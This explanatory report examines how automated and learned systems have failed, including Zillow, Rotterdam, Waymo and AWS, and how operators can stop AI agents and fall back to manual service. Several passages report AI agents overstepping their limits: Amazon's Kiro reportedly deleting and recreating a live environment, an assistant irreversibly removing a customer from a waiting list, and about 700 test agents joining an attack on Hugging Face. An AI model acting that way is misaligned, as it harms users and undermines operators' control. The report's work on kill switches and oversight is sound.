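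A company that buys houses at prices set by a model can lose money even if the model is right on average. Suppose 100 houses are each worth $400,000, and the model values half of them at $420,000 and half at $380,000. Its average error is zero. But if the company offers the model's estimates and the owners know what their houses are worth, only those offered $420,000 will accept. The company buys 50 houses, overpays by $20,000 on each and loses $1 million. Economists call this the winner's curse. It is unclear how much it contributed to Zillow's losses, because a falling market also leaves a company with houses it paid too much for.

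Zillow's executives decided to buy houses faster, and they could have stopped buying at any time. The model's forecasting errors would have cost the company much less if it had bought only 1,000 houses that quarter.

### Rotterdam's welfare model

The Dutch city of Rotterdam began using a machine-learning model in 2017 to look for welfare fraud. PS News (2023) reports that the city trained it on 12,707 past investigations. The model gave each of about 30,000 recipients a risk score. Its formal role was only advisory, as officials considered the scores when they chose whom to investigate.

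The consequences could still be severe. Lighthouse Reports describes home visits in which investigators reportedly sifted through laundry and counted toothbrushes. Small errors in people's paperwork led to benefit cuts, large repayment demands and sometimes the loss of all benefits. Feathers (2023) writes in *It Takes a Small Miracle to Learn Basic Facts About Government Algorithms* that the city used the algorithm to deny benefits to tens of thousands of people, but that seems to be the number who received a score rather than the number who lost money. It is unclear how many people suffered because of a wrong score.

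We know about the model's faults because journalists obtained its training data, model file and code, as Braun, Constantaras and colleagues explain in *Suspicion Machines Methodology*. The data covered personal matters, including people's mental health, relationships and languages. The journalists reconstructed the system and tested how it scored people. Their article, which the Rainforest Journalism Fund republished, concludes that the model discriminated by ethnicity and gender and was inaccurate.

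The city had already paused the model in 2021, after about four years of use and two years before the journalists published their findings. According to the article on the Rainforest Journalism Fund's site, government-backed auditors had found that residents couldn't tell whether the algorithm had flagged them, and that some of the data could produce biased results.

Caseworkers would find this kind of bias hard to notice, because one who visits a flagged household and finds nothing wrong learns only about that household. To see a pattern, someone would have to count the flags for each group and compare how many were justified. Rotterdam told Lighthouse Reports that it had never run code to check whether the model flagged vulnerable groups disproportionately.

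This model, like Amsterdam's, was trained on past investigations, so any bias in them may have made the problem worse. The city could have checked for this by investigating some recipients at random and comparing the results with the model's scores, though that would have meant bothering people it had no reason to suspect.

### Waymo's cars in the blackout

On 20 December 2025 a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, had 829 cars in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 pm. Its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop. If the software is uncertain, a car may also send a remote worker a request to confirm that it can go, and it stays where it is until the worker answers.

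This usually works. *Autonomously navigating the real world* (Waymo, 2025) reports that the company's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But at about 5 pm requests rose sharply, and the answers came late. Waymo (2026), a filing to California's regulator, counts 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in the affected area, including some with other causes, such as ordinary congestion. In more than 96% of the stops, the car drove on by itself, and Waymo had to send someone to retrieve the other cars. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, writes that more than 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but it apparently mistook the number of stops for the number of cars.

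Waymo declined to tell the city how many remote workers it has for each car, but a calculation shows how quickly a queue like this can grow. Suppose the staff can answer 20 requests a minute. If 18 arrive each minute, most cars get an answer quickly. If 30 arrive each minute, the queue grows by ten a minute. After half an hour, 300 cars are waiting, and the last one will wait 15 minutes.

Waymo introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when its fleet was smaller, and says they worked in smaller outages. Waiting for an answer makes sense when one car needs confirmation, but it causes trouble when a blackout makes hundreds of cars request it at once from the same small group of people. Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law, points out that some robotaxis were also blocking each other. Clearing them could have required moving particular cars first, which is difficult if the company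 handles each car independently.

City staff seem to have noticed the problem before Waymo did. Waymo says its cars had no notable trouble with dark signals in the first few hours. But according to the *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), a fire crew that reached the burning substation at 2:20 pm found a Waymo car blocking traffic. Both accounts could be true, since that car may have stopped for another reason. The city's emergency dispatchers began calling Waymo's hotline around 3 pm. Waymo suspended its service at 5:55 pm, but reports of problems peaked between 6 and 8 pm because the suspension did not immediately clear the cars from the streets.

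Nobody at city hall could stop Waymo's fleet. Dispatchers called the company's hotline 31 times, and one call lasted 53 minutes, mostly on hold. Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026) reports that the mayor texted Waymo's chief executive at 5:46 pm to say that a car was keeping a fire engine from an active fire. Firefighters can move a car themselves once Waymo releases it to them, but this takes them away from the emergency. According to SFMTA, the city had also needed a text from the mayor to get Waymo to respond to a problem six months earlier.

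The city identified 42 incidents involving driverless cars that afternoon and evening, compared with six on the previous Saturday. An ambulance arrived 40 minutes late, and a stalled car held up one public transport vehicle for 41 minutes. We don't know whether the delay harmed the patient. SFMTA warns that staff were too busy to report everything and that the cars' effects are hard to separate from the blackout's.

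Waymo now has an alert for sudden increases in requests for help, and can mark an area as blacked out so that its cars there send fewer requests. Cars in those areas will then make more decisions without a person when street conditions are least normal. This may be the right choice, given how well the cars handled most dark signals, but it makes the accuracy of their decisions more important. KQED reports that a city supervisor has asked Waymo about another traffic breakdown, on 4 July 2026.

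### Amazon's coding agent

Accounts conflict about the next failure, in mid-December 2025, when a service at AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing arm, stopped working. The Standard's *Amazons cloud unit hit was hit by least two outages* says the Financial Times reported that the interruption lasted 13 hours and began when engineers let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, make certain changes. Kiro reportedly decided to "delete and recreate the environment", meaning the existing setup. TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools* notes that the Financial Times relied on four unnamed people and that Amazon never published its internal report.

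Amazon replied that the cause was user error, not AI. It confirmed an interruption to Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their spending, in one of its 39 regions. The company blamed a misconfigured role (a set of permissions) and told the press that an engineer's role had allowed more than expected. It called the interruption brief but didn't say how long it lasted, and it denied the newspaper's claim that there had been a second outage.

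The two accounts of what happened to Cost Explorer may both be largely true. Amazon replied that the same thing could have happened with any tool, or by hand, without denying that Kiro played a part. That is fair with regard to the permissions, but it doesn't tell us whether a person would have chosen to delete the environment. The Stack's *AWS adds safeguards, denies AI agent caused outage* reports that an employee told the Financial Times the outages were "small but entirely foreseeable".

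The interruption at AWS apparently did customers little harm, and Amazon says none of them contacted the company about it. Amazon now requires a second person to review access to live systems. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* reports that it did not before. An agent's permissions act as its safety limits, and these seem to have been too loose. The agents that adjusted a plant's air in *Narrow and Deep* also sent commands they should not have sent, but a separate safety layer rejected them.

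### Two failures of fixed rules

The next two systems did not learn from data, but they are useful comparisons because they caused larger and faster failures than most of the learned systems did.

Knight Capital, an American broker that handled about 10% of trading in US-listed shares, used software to split customers' orders into smaller ones and send them to the exchanges. *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013), from the US financial regulator, the SEC, explains how the software went wrong on 1 August 2012. A technician had copied new code to seven servers but missed the eighth. That server still held a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new code reused the switch that had once activated it.

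The old function originally counted the shares it traded so that it would stop when an order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the software and did not retest the function. When the market opened in 2012, the eighth server kept trading after orders were complete. It turned 212 customer orders into about 4 million trades in 45 minutes, and Knight lost more than $460 million.

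An internal system had sent staff 97 e-mails about the error before the market opened, starting nearly an hour and a half earlier, but they didn't generally read such messages. Senior staff saw unusual positions build up once trading began. They had no procedure for disconnecting the software, and the tool they used to watch the positions could not stop the orders. Staff then removed the new code from the seven working servers, which activated the old function on those too. Knight's owners bore most of the loss, although some other traders got worse prices because of the orders. Knight later paid $12 million to settle the regulator's charges, according to SEC (2013).

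The AWS outage of October 2025 affected far more people. Computers look up each other's addresses in the domain name system, or DNS. At AWS, one program regularly writes a plan listing the addresses for DynamoDB, a database that many other AWS services rely on. Three copies of a second program apply the latest plan.

AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes what happened when one copy of the automation ran unusually slowly. The slow copy checked that no newer plan was in force, but was then delayed while another copy applied a newer one. It did not repeat the check, so it replaced the newer plan with its old one. The other copy, which was clearing away old plans, then deleted the old plan even though it was now live. The database's name no longer led to any address, and the automation could not repair the damage.

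Services that used this address failed immediately, at 11:48 pm Pacific time. Engineers found the source within 50 minutes and restored the addresses by 2:25 am, but related failures continued for another 12 hours. A program that manages AWS's servers had to re-establish contact with a huge number of machines, and many of its attempts timed out and went back into the queue. AWS had no established procedure for this, so engineers had to limit new work and restart parts of the program. Later, automatic health checks took working equipment out of service until engineers switched off the automatic removal.

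ThousandEyes' *AWS Outage Analysis* (2025) lists Slack and Snapchat among the affected services. Their users probably didn't know of DynamoDB. For nearly three hours, AWS customers also couldn't open support cases, because a fault in another program locked legitimate users out. AWS turned off the faulty DNS automation worldwide until it could fix it.

The failures at Knight and AWS show that even software that doesn't learn can act too fast for people or take down everything that depends on it. Learning adds another difficulty, because there may be no single faulty instruction to remove, as at Zillow. Engineers at Knight and AWS could identify the exact step that failed, and AWS could plan a specific repair.

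### Comparing the cases

| Case | What the system decided | What went wrong | Time until someone noticed | Who could stop it | Who bore the cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zillow, 2021 (learned) | Expected selling prices of houses | It overpaid, then demand weakened | Months | Executives | Shareholders and staff |
| Rotterdam, 2017–2021 (learned) | Risk scores for welfare recipients | Scores were biased and inaccurate | About four years | City officials | Welfare recipients |
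| Waymo, December 2025 (learned) | Whether to cross a dark junction or ask first | Requests exceeded what remote staff could handle | About two hours for a fire crew, probably longer for Waymo | Waymo | Emergency crews, at least one patient, passengers |
| AWS and Kiro, December 2025 (AI agent) | Reportedly, to delete and rebuild a system | Permissions were too broad | Unknown | AWS engineers | Apparently few customers |
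| Knight Capital, 2012 (fixed rules) | How to split and send share orders | Old code kept sending orders | Minutes, after staff missed earlier e-mails | Knight's staff, who had no procedure | Knight's owners, some other traders |
| AWS, October 2025 (fixed rules) | Which addresses to publish | It deleted the live addresses | Immediate, with the cause found in 50 minutes | AWS engineers | Customers and their users |

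Model drift explains only part of Zillow's losses. Its forecasts got worse as the market changed, but the losses were so large because the company was expanding at the same time. Zillow could have limited the damage by linking the number of houses it bought to the accuracy of its recent forecasts.

Two of the learned systems can be described as having a wrong objective, meaning that they pursued something other than what people needed from them. Rotterdam's model predicted the results of past investigations, but the city treated its output as a measure of suspicion. By waiting for an answer, a Waymo car avoided a risky crossing, but it apparently gave little weight to the ambulance behind it. Software also failed to do what its owner wanted at Andon Market, but the resulting surplus of candles did much less harm.

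In several of the cases, the people who saw the problem could not stop the system. San Francisco's dispatchers had to wait on hold, and Rotterdam's welfare recipients did not know whether they had been flagged. Knight's staff could physically have disconnected their software, but nobody had told them when to do it. Zillow's executives, by contrast, had all the authority they needed but used it late.

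The AWS outage and the Waymo stoppage were much larger because thousands of services relied on one set of addresses and hundreds of cars relied on one group of remote workers. In both cases a backlog then caused further problems. A city that gives every junction its own signal controller could have the same weakness if all the controllers need the same cloud service or the same operator's approval.

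How quickly people notice a failure probably depends more on the kind of decision than on whether the system is learned or follows fixed rules, though the table might suggest that failures of learned systems take longer to notice. A crashed website is obvious, but an unfair risk score looks like any other score, even if a person wrote the formula. Waymo's software is learned, and people noticed its failure within hours because the cars were standing in the road.

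None of these systems cut off anyone's power or water. We can't confirm whether a learned controller has ever done so elsewhere, but that isn't evidence that it hasn't happened, since water and power companies may have had failures that never became public.

### Failures that nobody hears about

These six cases became public for different reasons. Zillow had to inform its shareholders, and a regulator investigated Knight. The Kiro story came from unnamed employees. Lighthouse Reports (2023) made more than 100 requests for information in a dozen countries and chose Rotterdam for reasons other than the novelty of its system. Feathers reports that the journalists got some of the key files only because officials sent them by accident. Similar models in cities that disclose less may have the same faults.

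Waymo first claimed that the number of stops was confidential. The Voice of San Francisco, citing the San Francisco Chronicle, reports that a judge reprimanded the company for refusing to disclose the number at a hearing. Waymo released the total three weeks later, but not how long each stop lasted or where it happened.

We therefore can't use these cases to tell whether learned systems fail more often than other software. Suppose reporters hear about half of the outages that involve an AI agent but only one in 20 of the rest. One news story of each kind would then represent two AI failures and 20 ordinary ones. We would also need to know how many systems of each kind there are and how many decisions they make. Companies rarely publish their successes alongside their failures. Waymo did, reporting 7,000 crossings, but even so we don't know how many of the 1,593 stops happened at dark signals.

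Selective reporting also makes problems look easier to notice than they are. The table gives detection times only for failures that someone eventually found. A biased model that another city has never tested would be missing from it, however long the model had been in use. Mandatory reporting would help, and California already requires robotaxi companies to report stops of two minutes or more. But San Francisco, whose ambulances have to get past the stopped cars, still can't see the detailed figures.

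## Can the system be switched off and the service kept running?

After Waymo suspended its taxi service during the San Francisco blackout, stopped cars still blocked the streets. Even if the company had cleared every street at once, its passengers would have needed another way home. A utility that switches off a machine-learning system can have both problems, and its customers usually have no other supplier.

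### Stopping, safety and service

Suppose a waterworks treats 200,000 cubic metres a day, or about 8,300 an hour, and a learned model has been setting the coagulant dose far too low for 40 minutes. The operator presses a button to stop the model, but the pump still needs a dose setting. Depending on how the engineers set it up, the pump may keep the last rate, which is far too low, or shut off completely, which is worse. About 5,600 cubic metres of badly treated water is also on its way to the filters.

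The plant therefore needs a safe state that it can stay in for a while without hurting anyone. The operator might close the outlet to the mains and send the bad water to waste. Nobody would then drink it, but no new water would reach the town. Reservoirs holding 50,000 cubic metres would be empty in six hours at the normal rate of use.

To keep serving people for longer, the utility needs a fallback state, a simpler, tested way of operating without the system. Here the pump could dose in proportion to the flow while staff set the ratio with jar tests. The utility may have to run this way for days, because finding out why a model failed can take that long.

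Some services are easier to make safe than others. Traffic signals can switch to flashing red within seconds, and drivers then take turns, though fewer cars get through the junction. Disconnecting a power line may protect the equipment but endanger a patient who depends on a ventilator at home.

### What nine cyber agencies recommend

In their December 2025 guidance on AI in operational technology, CISA and eight other agencies recommend that operators set thresholds for returning to a system without AI, for example when the AI's performance falls too low, but they give no figures. A waterworks might switch if the water leaving the settling basins stays too cloudy for 15 minutes, or if the model's dose differs by more than 30% from the one in the staff's jar-test tables. A threshold based only on the model's own confidence would be weaker, since a model can assign high confidence to a wrong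 answer.

The agencies want every process that uses AI to have a failsafe that switches it back to conventional automation or manual work. Conventional automation is usually the better first fallback because it reacts faster than people, but the utility has to maintain it. Old software can be dangerous when it starts running again after years without a test, as Knight Capital's losses show.

The agencies also prefer that the plant push its data out to the AI system without giving the system standing access to the plant. An intruder who took over the AI system would then have no direct path to the pumps, and the plant could keep running if someone switched the system off. This works well for maintenance forecasts but not for software like K-water's dosing models, which have to send settings back. For these systems, the agencies advise limiting active control without a human in the loop, because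 a problem can grow before operators notice it.

Some industrial devices now come with built-in AI that may need an internet connection to work. The agencies tell operators to negotiate contracts that let them choose to turn off AI features and specify when they can do so. Operators should also ask whether the product can run on site without constant access to the supplier's cloud, which would help if the supplier withdrew its service.

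The guidance is sensible but voluntary. The agencies tell operators to plan how to bypass or replace a failed AI system, but don't say how long a plant should be able to run without it. A utility could follow the guidance and still have a fallback that works for only one shift.

### Stricter advice for AI agents

Agencies from the "Five Eyes" intelligence partners (Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom) published guidance in May 2026. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026) advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad or unrestricted access. This seems to rule out an agent that sets chlorine doses, although the agencies also observe that agents increasingly operate in critical infrastructure.

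The agencies want people to be able to interrupt an agent during a task and reverse what it has done. A person should approve any high-impact or hard-to-undo action, and the designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval. Agents should not be able to change their own permissions.

Agents can also create sub-agents and pass tasks along chains that operators can't always see. The agencies therefore recommend that delegated authority expire. An operator can't deliberately stop a sub-agent she doesn't know about, but if its permission lasts only an hour, it will lose access anyway.

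By default, an uncertain agent should stop and ask a person. Waymo's cars did much the same at junctions where the traffic lights were out, and their requests overwhelmed the staff. If a utility's 50 agents all lost the same sensor feed, they could create a similar backlog of requests. The agencies partly address this by recommending that a system keep some of its functions when others fail.

Australia's standard for AI agents in government, described in the Digital Transformation Agency's *Agentic AI addendum introduction*, calls for kill switches and ways to restore the last known safe state. Restoring a database from a backup may be easy, but physical damage such as a flooded street is harder to reverse.

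### Following a stop command

Suppose a water main bursts at 2 am and the utility's agent starts managing the response. It plans to reroute water through a second main and creates two sub-agents, one to buy parts and one to notify customers. At 2:20 the supervisor notices that the agent has the wrong street and tells it to stop.

Homeland Security News Wire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* points out that an order to stop is of little use if the agent can keep using its tools. Stopping the model ends its planning, but the tools may keep working on earlier instructions. The Indian Express's *OpenAI’s new kill switch can stop ‘rogue’ AI models in 35 seconds* reports that OpenAI says it can halt the output of a job on its internal systems within 35 seconds. But halting a model's output doesn't cancel a command that a valve has already received.

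| Under way at 2:20 | If only the main agent stops | What staff should do |
|---|---|---|
| The main agent is planning its next step | Planning ends | Cancel the task and keep the log |
| A sub-agent is notifying customers in the wrong street | It may continue | Cancel it and correct the messages it has sent |
| An order for parts is waiting for the 6 am batch | The order goes out at 6 am | Cancel it, or have a person approve it |
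| A pump has a command to raise the pressure at 3 am | The pressure rises at 3 am | Cancel the command |
| A large valve is halfway through closing | It keeps closing | Let it finish or reopen it slowly, because a sudden change can send a surge through the pipes |
| One main is shut, but the second isn't open yet | A district has no water | Open the second main, or reopen the first if it is sound |

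Staff can normally cancel any command the software hasn't sent yet. Once equipment has started to move, someone has to judge whether it is safer to complete the action or reverse it. Cancelling everything automatically would be a mistake when two actions belong together, such as closing one main and opening another, because it could leave only one of them done. Engineers can reduce this risk by giving both steps to a local controller that opens the second main and confirms the flow before it shuts the first.

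The supervisor's stop button should first block new commands at the point where they enter the plant's network. It should then revoke the credentials of every agent and sub-agent and hold the queues until a person has reviewed them. Staff should then check the valves and pressures with instruments, since an agent's report of what it did may be wrong.

Gulf News' *AI’s kill switch* cites August guidance from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre that ending AI agents' own processes may not be enough to stop them. Emergency controls may also have to restrict network access and cut the links between the agents and the computers that run their models.

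A stop command cannot undo everything a system has already done. GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026) describes an AI assistant that, while booking gym classes, removed another customer from a waiting list and could not reverse the removal. A false notice from a waterworks to boil drinking water would also be hard to take back, because some people would miss the correction.

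A utility can test in advance how much of an AI agent's work its stop command halts. Tsipursky proposes a drill for network operators in *Broadband's AI Safety Test Must Start With a Failed Stop Command*. A test agent starts several harmless simulated changes, including a queued update and a message to a supplier, and an employee withdraws its permission halfway through. Staff then check independently whether the queued actions and sub-tasks stopped, whether the credentials still work and whether the logs recorded everything. He has since extended the argument to water utilities in Water Online's *A Water Utility's AI Stop Command Must Reach Every Pending Task*.

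Homeland Security News Wire argues that such drills should involve agents working together. In July 2026, about 700 of roughly 1,200 OpenAI test agents that were meant to work separately joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Tests of single agents can therefore miss what a group will do. Both articles are opinion pieces, and neither gives results from a drill at a real utility.

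### What manual operation needs

Keeping one extra person at a control panel around the clock takes 168 hours of work a week. At 40 hours each, that is 4.2 people, or about five allowing for holidays and illness. If manual operation needs two extra people on every shift, the utility has to find about ten who know the plant. It may no longer employ them, particularly if it bought the software to save on staff.

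A shift team of four at K-water's Hwaseong plant could not reproduce by hand what the models do every few minutes across eight treatment processes. They would need simpler automation for most of the processes and would probably use more chemicals to leave a margin for error. A fallback can be less efficient as long as the water stays safe.

The staff also need practice because people who only supervise a process lose the skill to run it, as Bainbridge argued. If five teams share one day of manual operation a month, each gets only two or three days a year. The utility should hold some of these days in difficult conditions, such as after heavy rain, because clear river water is easier to treat.

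Written procedures have to match the plant as it is now. If the utility has replaced a pump since the last revision, someone following the old instructions may go to the wrong valve. Staff also need a copy they can read when the network is down.

Working instruments matter just as much. If a faulty turbidity meter caused the model's error, an operator who relies on the same meter will probably make the same mistake. CISA and its partners suggest training staff to check the AI's output against other evidence, such as vibration and temperature sensors, voltage readings and their own senses.

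If staff can't keep the main equipment running, the utility needs other ways to serve people. A Ukrainian government order of 23 November 2026, which concerns war damage, not AI, gives an idea of what this involves. According to Fraza's news report *В Україні готують графіки обмеження водопостачання*, cities of more than 100,000 people must plan for the destruction or failure of each critical sewage pumping station. The plans must cover bypass pipes, mobile pumps, backup power and fuel. Because a city that can't pump sewage away may also have to restrict its water supply, officials must draw up rationing schedules, choose places to hand out drinking water and arrange supplies for hospitals.

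### What happened in real reversions

There is little public evidence on how well utilities manage without their usual controls. *The Password Was Still the Factory Default*, a newsletter article by Hammer that draws on official records, describes an attack on a water booster station near Aliquippa, Pennsylvania, in November 2023. Hackers reached a controller through the internet, and the operators took it offline and ran the station by hand. This is encouraging, but running a whole treatment works by hand would be much harder, because a booster station mainly pumps water that another plant has already treated.

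Hammer also describes a ransomware attack in February 2020 that left operators at an American gas company unable to use their screens. The attack did not affect the controllers, and CISA found that the company never lost control, but the company still shut down. So even a company that can put its equipment in a safe condition may not be able to keep operating. Federal rules require gas pipeline operators to have a rehearsed way of returning to manual operation.

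The cases in which people have switched off learned systems were less demanding. Amsterdam's caseworkers went back to screening welfare applications after a short pilot, so they had little time to lose the skill. On the German heating network, the old rules took over automatically, but this was at a research site. There seems to be no published account of a public utility that turned off a learned controller and served its customers manually for several days. Utilities may have done this in private drills, but until one publishes its results, outsiders have little reason to assume that it would go smoothly.

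### Montana's missing shutdown rule

Montana's Right to Compute Act nearly included the requirements these utilities need. As introduced in January 2025, the Montana Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 212* (2025) would have required deployers to be able to disable an AI system's control of critical infrastructure and return to human control within a reasonable time. It would also have required them to consider the disruption a full shutdown would cause, and to review and test a plan for continuing without the AI.

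The Montana Legislature's records show that the bill's sponsor, Daniel Zolnikov, requested an amendment that replaced "shutdown capabilities" in the bill's title with "a risk management policy". MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom* confirms that legislators removed the shutdown requirement before the bill passed. The governor signed the weaker version on 16 April 2025. Confusion about the shutdown requirement persists partly because Montana Free Press' *2025 Capitol Tracker* (2025) still summarises the bill as requiring shutdowns.

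The Montana Legislature's *Infrastructure controlled by critical artificial intelligence system* (2025), now in force, only requires a deployer to develop a "reasonable" risk management policy, taking a recognised framework into account. The deployer can do this after deploying the system, and the law sets no deadline. A plan prepared under federal requirements also counts. The deployer doesn't have to prove that it can stop the AI or run the facility without it.

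Some systems may be exempt even from this duty. The Montana Legislature's *SB 212* (2025) covers only AI that makes, or is a substantial factor in making, a "consequential decision", a term the act never defines. It also excludes AI intended for "a narrow procedural task", and a utility could argue that adjusting a dose every five minutes is such a task.

The act could also make it harder for a Montana city to require a shutdown switch at a private utility. Governments there may restrict the private use of computing only if the restriction is necessary and narrowly tailored to a compelling public interest. The original bill listed being able to shut down AI-controlled infrastructure as such an interest, but the final act lists only having a risk management policy. The list isn't exhaustive, so a city could still argue that a shutdown switch protects the public.

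IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated* reports that a bill introduced in Congress in July 2026 would require the developers of the most powerful AI systems to be able to halt them. It also notes that shutting down a model could disrupt critical services that rely on it. Such a law would therefore give utilities another reason to have a fallback.

### How many agencies are ready?

The claim that fewer than a third of US federal agencies have a documented procedure for shutting down AI agents is based on a figure of 29% from a March 2026 survey, published in Market Connections' *From Adoption to Accountability* (2026). The survey covered more than 200 government technology executives, according to Government Executive's *Agencies eye agentic AI but readiness questions linger* (2026). The 29% is therefore a share of executives, not agencies, and several of them may work for the same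 agency.

Many of these executives' agencies had no agents to shut down. About 22% of respondents reported a pilot under way and 15% a full or partial implementation, for a total of 37% if the groups don't overlap. The published results don't show how many of this 37% lacked a shutdown procedure. The share of respondents with agents but no procedure could be anywhere from 8%, if all 29% with a procedure had agents, to 37%, if none of them did.

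Only 8% reported a defined framework for responding to incidents, even though 84% had documented policies for escalating problems and 79% held structured reviews after incidents. Respondents may have understood "framework" to mean something more formal. The report recommends a single platform for overseeing AI agents. ServiceNow, which sponsored the survey, sells software for managing them, so it benefits if agencies feel unprepared.

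Banks may be no better prepared. American Banker's *72% of banks lack AI model 'kill switches,' failure reporting* quotes an interviewee who says that "a kill switch you haven't tested in production isn't a control." The interviewee wants a rehearsed plan that names who has the authority to use the switch, what triggers it, what the fallback is, and who tells the regulator and customers. A water utility would need the same kind of plan, and it should test the switch when demand is low and reservoirs are full.

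## Who controls the system when its owner loses power?

A plan for switching off a system has to name someone with the authority to do it. By the time anyone needs the plan, that person may have resigned, lost an election or gone to prison. Somebody else may have the passwords by then, and the system will still carry out commands from anyone who can log in.

### Authority and access

Suppose a court removes the director of a waterworks, but nobody closes her administrator account. The next day she logs in from home and lowers the minimum pressure in one district. The software accepts the change because her password is correct. The court's order does not stop her from controlling the pumps until someone with access to the system carries it out.

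Three kinds of access matter most. People with credentials, such as passwords and digital keys, can give the system commands. People who physically hold the servers can copy the data or unplug the machines. People with update rights, often the supplier, can replace the model, its targets or its safety limits. Different people can hold each kind of access, so a new government may occupy a control room but be unable to use the system, while a supplier on another continent can still change it or shut it down.

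### Myanmar's cameras

On 14 December 2020 Myanmar's authorities began using 335 surveillance cameras in eight townships of the capital, Naypyidaw. The system could recognise faces and licence plates and send an alert when it found someone on a wanted list. Seven weeks later the army overthrew the elected government and took control of the capital and its cameras. Human Rights Watch (2021) warned in March that this seriously threatened people's rights, because the army was increasingly using deadly force against protesters.

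The army's interest in the technology is fairly well documented. The Japan Times (2022), citing three unnamed people with direct knowledge, reports that local authorities had started new camera projects for at least five cities since the coup. South China Morning Post's *Chinese-built surveillance systems spread across junta-ruled Myanmar, including hundreds of Huawei cameras* cites an army captain who had defected and who described soldiers staffing camera control rooms. Reuters could not verify his account.

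There is less evidence about what the cameras were used for. An activist told the Thomson Reuters Foundation (2021) that he and others believed the police and army were using them to track demonstrations. Their fear is reasonable given what the cameras can do, but these reports don't show that a face match led to any particular arrest. Such a link would be hard to prove because people who are arrested rarely learn how the police found them.

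### Afghanistan's databases

When the Taliban captured Kabul on 15 August 2021, they took over a government that had spent years collecting fingerprints, iris scans and family details, largely with foreign money. *New Evidence that Biometric Data Systems Imperil Afghans*, published by Human Rights Watch in March 2022, examines six systems. The table combines its findings with a PBS figure for the army and police payroll.

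| System | Whose data it held | What is known about Taliban access |
|---|---|---|
| National identity cards | Card holders | A Taliban commander claimed that his unit could reach national biometric systems |
| US military biometrics | At least 2.5 million people, including Afghans who worked on US-funded projects | The Taliban seized handheld devices that stored some of the records |
| Afghan police biometrics | Soldiers, police and criminal suspects | Unknown |
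| Army and police payroll | More than 700,000 people | Disputed |
| Intelligence agency payroll | The agency's staff | A former official said the Taliban had seized equipment, but nobody has confirmed that they could read the data |
| Supreme Court payroll | Judges and their families | Judges were convinced that the Taliban had access, on indirect evidence |

The dispute over the army and police payroll shows that having authority over data is different from having access to it. A United Nations employee reasoned that the data belonged to the Afghan government, so the Taliban had unfettered access once they became the government. But a former government adviser told Human Rights Watch that ministry staff had lost access a week before Kabul fell, and that the staff believed the United States had taken the servers out of the country. If that is right, the Taliban gained whatever legal claim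 the old government had to the data but did not get the data itself. Another former official said the Taliban did get into the system, and the US government did not give a substantive answer.

The seizure of the handheld devices is better established. National Security Archive (2021), citing the news site The Intercept, reports that US military sources confirmed it. Each device could store several thousand profiles, including the US agency a person worked for. A former Afghan commander said the Taliban held him for 12 days, scanned his eyes and fingerprints with one of the devices, and told him they would kill him if it confirmed he had been in the military. It found no match. Biometric Update, a trade publication, takes this as a possible sign that the Taliban could not reach the main databases. The commander's record may also have been missing only from that device.

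It is harder to know whether the records led the Taliban to anyone. Human Rights Watch documented the killing or forced disappearance of 47 former members of the security forces in the first eleven weeks, but didn't trace these cases to a database. One judge said the Taliban had searched his or her mother's house, and that only the Supreme Court's system contained the address. Judges also said that fingerprints had helped the Taliban identify a colleague at a passport office, but they had learned this from a group chat. The Taliban could also have learned addresses from neighbours, informers or paper files. They were reportedly using fingerprint scanners to find soldiers on buses as early as 2016, and Privacy International's *Afghanistan* says the source of the scanners' data is unclear.

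The Taliban also needed people who knew the systems. They ordered a court administrator to hand over his password for a database of criminal cases. According to a person familiar with another system, the Taliban detained two senior employees of the company that maintained it to force the company to keep it running, but the company refused.

### From records to services

The camera and payroll database cases apply only partly to a dosing model or a signal controller, because cameras and databases provide information, while these systems send commands to equipment. Nobody can take back a database that a captor has copied, and the copy stays useful for years with little maintenance. Control of a waterworks is useful only while the pumps and sensors work and chemicals keep arriving. The rightful owner may be able to end the captor's control by revoking a password, but if treatment also stops,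 the town loses its water.

Someone who captures a system can put it to a new use without changing its software. The cameras in Naypyidaw could be used to find protesters as well as car thieves once somebody added the protesters' names to the wanted list. The same could be done with a power company's software that decides which districts to disconnect in a shortage, using a ranking that protects hospitals. A new ruler who can edit the ranking could have the districts that voted against him disconnected first. The forecasts and the switching program would not change, and engineers who tested the model would find nothing wrong with it. There is no evidence from Myanmar or Afghanistan that anyone has done this to a service, but it would take less technical skill than searching a biometric database.

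### Suppliers that can cut off a customer

Nayara Energy operates an Indian refinery that can process 400,000 barrels of oil a day. The Russian oil company Rosneft owns 49.13% of Nayara, and on 18 July 2025 the European Union included the firm in new sanctions against Russia. Microsoft then suspended its services to Nayara. Outlook Business' *Microsoft Suspends Services to Russia-Backed Nayara, Firm Turns to India's Rediff* reports that employees lost access to Outlook e-mail and Teams meetings. In a statement carried by The Week's *Microsoft suspends services to Nayara co sues firm in Delhi High Court* (2025), Nayara said it had also lost access to its own data, despite having fully paid for its licences.

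Nayara moved its communications to Rediff, an Indian provider, and sued Microsoft in the Delhi High Court. According to the company's account in WorldECR (2025), a journal on sanctions and export controls, the court issued notice on a Monday and Microsoft restored the services two days later, before the hearing. The court said Nayara could return to court if the problem recurred. The lawsuit probably helped, but Microsoft's reasons are unclear because it didn't immediately comment.

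The refinery reduced its output at about this time, but Hydrocarbon Processing's *Microsoft restores services to Russia-backed Nayara Energy* (2025) attributes this to a shortage of fuel storage and to shipowners who wanted to end their contracts, not to the loss of e-mail. Nothing in these reports suggests that the suspension affected the plant's control software. A refinery whose control models ran in a supplier's cloud could not have replaced them as quickly as Nayara replaced its e-mail.

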